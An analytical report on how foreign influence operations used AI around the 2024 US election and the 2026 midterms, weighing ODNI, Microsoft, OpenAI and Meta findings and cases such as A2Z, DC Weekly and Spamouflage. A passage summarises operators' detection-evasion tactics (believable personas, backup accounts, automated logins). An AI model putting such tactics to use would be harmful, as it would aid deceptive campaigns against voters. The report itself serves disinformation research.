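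Scope explains more of the difference between Microsoft's and ODNI's statements. Microsoft's evidence on China included Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election and AI-generated images that Chinese accounts spread during the 2023 Maui wildfires. ODNI's ranking covered only content about the US election, so it left out the extensive Chinese AI operation during Taiwan's elections that CyberScoop mentioned in its account of the September briefing. China could therefore have been the more distinctive user of AI worldwide while Russia produced more AI content about Harris and Trump. Neither Microsoft nor ODNI published counts, so how much the timing mattered remains unclear.

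Most of this Chinese activity came from Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts. Microsoft calls the group behind it Taizi Flood (formerly Storm-1376). In the spring of 2024, the group used hundreds of accounts to inflame arguments over pro-Palestinian protests at American universities. Some posed as student protesters and copied text from real accounts, including directions to demonstrations. Others posted left-leaning messages in right-wing groups, which Microsoft thought was either a deliberate provocation or a misreading of the audience.

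Another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1852, posted short videos mocking Biden. Some received hundreds of thousands of views, far more than Spamouflage's campaigns. Microsoft described the videos as original and did not attribute them to AI. The same report mentions a Chinese actor that had used generative AI with little or no impact, but its section on China does not identify the actor or the content.

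### Attacks on members of Congress

A month after ODNI said that China was not using AI to target US election outcomes, Microsoft reported that Spamouflage had been attacking Republican members of Congress since July, and more heavily since September. It linked the group to China's Ministry of Public Security.

| Target | When | Line of attack | Response reported by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Barry Moore, Alabama | Between July and October | His support for Israel, often in antisemitic language | Some engagement from real users |
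| Senator Marco Rubio, Florida | Between July and October | Corruption; about two dozen accounts took part | No figure |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | From late September | Criticism of her, then promotion of her opponent, Gloria Johnson | Virtually no authentic engagement |
| Representative Michael McCaul, Texas | From mid-October | Abuse of power and insider trading | No figure |

Microsoft's account of these attacks does not mention AI, so it neither contradicts nor confirms ODNI's statement. A short comment offers few clues about whether a person or a model wrote it. The attacks on Blackburn and McCaul began around or after the date of ODNI's statement. Rubio's seat was not on the ballot in 2024, so the posts about him may not count as an attempt to influence an election outcome.

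ODNI and Microsoft agree more closely on China's targets. In July ODNI was only monitoring for possible Chinese attacks on down-ballot candidates. By early September it knew of actual attempts, which its October update described as aimed at candidates of either party. All four of Microsoft's examples were Republicans, but that is too few to show a partisan preference, and each had publicly denounced the Chinese government. McCaul best fits ODNI's emphasis on Taiwan, since China had sanctioned him in 2023 after he visited the island. The attacks on Moore concerned Israel, so the reason for choosing a target did not always appear in the posts.

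ODNI and Microsoft both found that China was trying to influence congressional races, but neither published evidence that China used AI to do so. OpenAI did have direct evidence that Spamouflage used AI in other work.

### What OpenAI and Meta saw of Spamouflage

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered Spamouflage, among other operations, and found that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased their audiences. Nine months later, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts that were again producing short comments and images in Spamouflage's style. The material attacked Cai Xia, a dissident who had taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. Fake accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted it on X, where it drew little response.

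The same operator also ran a more successful campaign, which made OpenAI hesitate to attribute the activity to Spamouflage. It used ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles into long Spanish ones about crime, homelessness and political conflict in the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the day ChatGPT produced them. One article was labeled as sponsored, and the operator had also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. OpenAI placed the campaign in the fourth of the Breakout Scale's six categories because the sites were widely read, but it could not measure how many people read the articles.

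AI made the articles quicker to write in Spanish, and at least some were probably published in exchange for payment. One headline concerned "destructive competition" in US elections. Because the article was intended for Latin American readers, it is still consistent with ODNI's finding that China used AI to shape global views without trying to influence US election outcomes.

In 2023 Meta removed thousands of Spamouflage accounts and said the network, active on more than 50 platforms, appeared to be the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation, according to The Verge. That finding concerned the accounts' behavior and is little help in judging their use of AI. In May 2024 Meta reported AI-generated images from a separate Chinese network that targeted Sikh communities around the world, according to The Verge.

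### Data centers and tariffs

More recent Chinese operations have targeted American arguments about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

OpenAI called the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to make comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Fake accounts posted the strips beside links to genuine news stories. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. ODNI had reported a similar arrangement in July 2024, in which Chinese government bodies were working with a technology company to produce covert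 content more efficiently.

The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to accounts automatically and to polish internal reports on how to avoid detection. One report recommended building believable everyday personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts and mixing ordinary posts with advertisements. OpenAI did not establish that using ChatGPT made the accounts harder to catch.

The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticized American trade and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping, China's leader. A connected group of accounts on X falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, although none of those posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI placed this campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and found little authentic engagement with either campaign. OpenAI compared the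 attacks on its reputation with Spamouflage's 2022 campaign against Lynas, a mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas.

OpenAI has a stake in both subjects because the second campaign targeted it and its business needs data centers. Its records are good evidence that the accounts existed and of what their operators requested. They do not show that opposition to data centers comes from China, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had.

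OpenAI could not explain why the operators had chosen an American model. It had reported in February 2026 that China's approach to such operations emphasizes Chinese models that operators download and run themselves, where OpenAI cannot observe their use. These two campaigns may therefore not be typical of how Chinese groups now use AI.

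## What "limited uplift" meant and how well it was tested

### Four claims about different things

The four sources agreed less than the phrase "limited uplift" suggests. An operation can increase its output, extend its reach or get better at evading detection without doing the other two.

ODNI's description of AI as an accelerant rather than a revolution mostly concerned how operators made their content. Franklin and colleagues at Meta wrote in August 2024 that AI had given operators only "incremental" productivity gains and had not impeded the company's ability to disrupt them. OpenAI reported in October that it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in operators' ability to build viral audiences. Microsoft analysts found in April 2024 that simple forgeries, such as invented news stories carrying a real outlet's logo, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video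 they had assessed.

| Source | Output | Reach | Evasion of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | AI improved and sped up parts of operations | No assessment of impact; foreign actors behind in targeting and distribution | Foreign actors behind in getting past AI tools' restrictions unnoticed; detection tools often caught fakes |
| Meta | Incremental gains | No general finding on AI's effect | No loss of ability to disrupt networks |
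| OpenAI | Large gains in some cases | No viral or lasting audiences through its models | Heavy reliance on a model made one network easier to disrupt |
| Microsoft | Russia, China and Iran all used AI; no totals | Simple forgeries beat fully synthetic video | Audiences often spotted public deepfakes; no general finding on platforms' detection |

No column contains a full finding from all four. Microsoft's finding also covers only fully synthetic videos. The same analysts thought that mixed material, such as a little fake audio over real footage, was more convincing and cheaper to make. They considered fake audio more dangerous than fake video, especially in a phone call or private message, where nobody else can point out the flaws. They also expected people to be easier to fool during a crisis, or when they didn't know the person in the fake. The video about Tim Walz, in which a man posed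 as a former student few Americans had heard of, fits that last warning whether or not AI was involved.

Microsoft published no view counts for the comparison. It also cautioned that any sophisticated deepfake in November would probably be made with a tool that was not yet on the market, so the April finding was not a forecast for the whole campaign.

### How OpenAI rated reach

OpenAI based its judgments about reach on the Breakout Scale, which was devised by Ben Nimmo, who later co-wrote OpenAI's threat reports. *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, defines six categories. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation spreads either to several platforms or to several communities, and a Category Three operation does both. In Category Four, mainstream media amplify the operation. In Category Five, celebrities,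 political candidates or other prominent people do. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence.

OpenAI placed all four of the networks that had posted election content in Category Two. Its October 2024 ratings included these:

| Operation | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax about a Russian bot | Upper end of Three | Posts about it spread across platforms and drew press inquiries |
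| Stop News | Three (lowered to Two in 2025) | Apparent partnerships with local organizations |
| A2Z | Top of Two | Real people sometimes replied, on two platforms |
| Rwandan election network | Potentially Two | Its hashtags sometimes trended nationally |
| Storm-2035 | Low end of Two | Several platforms, but no sign that real people spread the content |
| Corrupt Comment, which attacked Alexei Navalny's foundation | One | Most accounts had no followers |

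The highest rating went to a hoax about AI. On 18 June 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out, including an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and the wrong model name. The models had generated some of the account's earlier posts, on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat, for a user who was probably in the United States and mostly wanted to start arguments.

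The original post received five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI thought people liked the story partly because it confirmed their belief that Russian trolls can be laughably inept.

Someone apparently wrote the error message by hand, so its high rating is not evidence of what AI can do for an operation. The other ratings have the same problem, because they measure how far an operation spread, whatever the cause. For example, the Chinese campaign that OpenAI later placed in Category Four got its articles into Latin American newspapers at least partly by paying for them. To measure uplift in reach, OpenAI would have needed to know how far the same operation would have spread without AI, and it had no such comparison.

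### A2Z: more accounts, few followers

A2Z, the US-based network that mostly praised Azerbaijan, is the clearest case of high output with low reach. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write account biographies, analyze other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least 11 languages. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and suspected there were more. It judged that an operation of this size would probably once have required a large team of trolls, with the added costs and risk of leaks. OpenAI did not say how many people ran A2Z, so the labor saved is an estimate.

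Few people followed the accounts. The most popular one OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and a typical one had around 15 to 25. Facebook posts usually drew five reactions or fewer, and the most successful drew 36. Real people sometimes replied, in several languages, though some replied to contradict the fake account.

The Rwandan network followed the same pattern. It posted thousands of times, and some accounts posted hundreds of times an hour, but OpenAI found no post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. The volume also made the network easier to recognize, because there are only so many ways to phrase a short message on one theme, and the more versions a model writes, the more obvious their similarity becomes.

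Relying on AI at every stage made A2Z fragile too. After OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and remained inactive throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-written but had not come from OpenAI's models. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed an influence operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked to the same actor. The actor had apparently found another AI supplier. OpenAI therefore has strong evidence that it disrupted the operation in the summer of 2024, but much weaker evidence that it did lasting damage.

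### Whether the agreement counts as confirmation

The four organizations' similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they would be if each had worked alone, because the organizations traded leads and cited one another. OpenAI began investigating Stop News because of a Meta report and Storm-2035 because of a Microsoft report. Meta cited OpenAI on Doppelganger, and ODNI officials compared findings with technology companies. Much of the agreement therefore concerns the same few operations.

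However, an investigator can still find new evidence from a shared lead. Starting from Microsoft's report on Storm-2035, OpenAI found X accounts that Microsoft had not mentioned, and most of their posts also drew little engagement. OpenAI found A2Z through an internal investigation, without a tip from any of the other three. The companies' agreement is stronger evidence than a single finding but weaker than several independent ones.

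### Operations the companies didn't catch

The companies could describe only the operations they had caught, and they often caught them early. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2024* (2025) says the company removed five networks "before they were able to build authentic audiences". A small following in such a case partly reflects how quickly Meta acted. An operation that used AI well enough to escape notice would not appear in the companies' evidence. Publishing takedowns also makes a company's defenses look good.

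This objection has several answers. Some operations had years to find an audience and still failed. Doppelganger dates from at least 2022, and the campaign behind Storm-2035 from at least 2020. The fake with the best-documented success in 2024, the hit-and-run video about Kamala Harris, used an actor. A fake that reached millions of Americans would also have been hard to hide from journalists and outside researchers, whoever made it. That last argument works well for public posts but poorly for phone calls and private messages, where outsiders can see very little and where Microsoft thought AI audio was most likely to deceive people.

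Self-interest doesn't explain everything the companies published. OpenAI gave a Category Four rating to a campaign that had used OpenAI's own product. Franklin and colleagues also had a reason besides Meta's reputation to avoid exaggerating the threat. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded Russia's best-known troll farm, had used its failures to evade takedowns to get press coverage that made his operations seem to be everywhere. Exaggeration could have made the 2024 operations seem similarly widespread.

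### What engagement figures leave out

Likes and follower counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess influence is to measure how behavior changed compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. None of the four sources attempted that for 2024. The Breakout Scale is designed to let analysts compare operations without measuring changes in the targets' behavior, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*.

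The main reply is that a post nobody sees can't persuade anybody, so very low engagement figures are reasonable evidence of little effect, even though high figures wouldn't prove a large one. But people can read a post without liking or sharing it, and some operations don't need a large audience.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral but misses those meant to build relationships or join communities. It quotes Anthropic, which called for new measures after its 2025 investigation and expected such operations to become more common as AI made them easier to run. A2Z's accounts, for example, replied in conversations that other people had started, so their follower counts are a poor guide to how many people read them. OpenAI's low engagement figures still suggest that few readers cared about the replies,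 but OpenAI gave no count of views.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

The closest thing to a comparison with and without AI comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that Microsoft listed among Storm-1516's outlets. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date, they used a model to rewrite articles taken mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the switch from an article that included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked text showed that the operators also used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to choose which to use.

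Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and including them would have exaggerated the gain. Articles also covered a wider mix of topics. Their average entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread more evenly across topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics, because the researchers calculated entropy within each article. Guns and crime featured more heavily after the switch, even when the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

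Wack and colleagues then tested whether the articles' quality had declined. They selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Participants read an article and rated their agreement with its main claim and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51).

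DC Weekly therefore more than doubled its output after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness per reader. That is a larger gain than Meta's "incremental" suggests, although Meta was describing many networks rather than one site. The researchers could not rule out the effect of other changes the operation made at the same time. They also recruited the readers for their survey, so it doesn't show that AI brought the site a larger audience.

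The results on evasion were mixed. Searching for a sentence from a rewritten article no longer led to the original, but the pictures still matched, and the leaked notes exposed the method.

DC Weekly helped spread at least one successful story, a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. That would probably qualify as Category Five under Nimmo's definitions. Wack and colleagues thought the site's ordinary news served mainly as a backdrop that made such inventions look credible. AI made that news cheaper to produce, but nobody has measured how much that news contributed to the story's success.

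### AI becomes standard, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 (Zhou, 2025, *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*). That implies roughly 50 in July 2024, in the middle of the presidential campaign. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the count doesn't measure how many people saw the content.

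In October 2025, OpenAI reported that operators were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, and were increasingly combining several companies' models. One case was a network, probably Chinese, that posted about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. OpenAI thought AI had given these operators more convenience in research tasks but not necessarily more capability. It rated the network Category Two, and part of the network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. The two Chinese campaigns OpenAI described in June 2026 also drew little engagement.

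Meta's assessment has changed more. In its August 2026 threat report, the company said AI-generated content had gone from an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups a year earlier to a "near-standard component" of influence operations. Some operators now use AI to give an invented person matching photos, videos, a biography and research articles. Meta still considers platform defenses a bottleneck for these operations because the defenses target behavior rather than content. It had not seen extensive, large-scale use of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but it warned that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

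One network in the report used AI to try to increase its reach directly. An Israeli influence-for-hire operation connected an AI company's model to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote relevant comments under the posts of its main accounts. The comments were meant to make those posts look popular so that platforms would show them to more people. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Meta did not report how many of them were real or how many the comments had attracted, so the case is stronger evidence that the network tried to increase its reach than that it succeeded.

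The spread of AI also makes uplift harder to measure, because Meta's August 2026 report contains no network without it for comparison.

### The 2026 midterms

Reporters described widespread use of AI before the midterms but gave few measurements of its effect. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that new Russian operations included AI-generated disinformation. Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) reported that hostile states were using chatbots to plan large propaganda campaigns, although it was unclear whether they were using them to target the midterms.

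Using a chatbot for planning and office work can also expose an operation. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. OpenAI's disclosure provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal monitoring had shrunk since 2024 and that the government's cooperation with industry had weakened. A lack of reported successes in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that influence operations failed than it was in 2024.

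One case challenges the 2024 finding on reach. On 20 October 2026, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516 and judged that it was probably AI-generated. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former FMIC director Jessica Brandt. That is far more than the tens of thousands who saw the AI-altered clip of Harris in 2024, but well below the roughly 5 million views of the Walz video. The case shows that an AI-generated accuser can now attract a large audience. A human actor might have drawn as many viewers, in which case AI saved the group some work but did not increase the video's reach.

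AI also spread the Talarico story in a way that none of the four sources' 2024 assessments had examined. Almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. Google's AI Overview did the same and cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Brandt thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident, since a new accusation can circulate for hours before anyone publishes a reliable rebuttal for a chatbot to find. NewsGuard's test didn't measure how many voters asked the same question.
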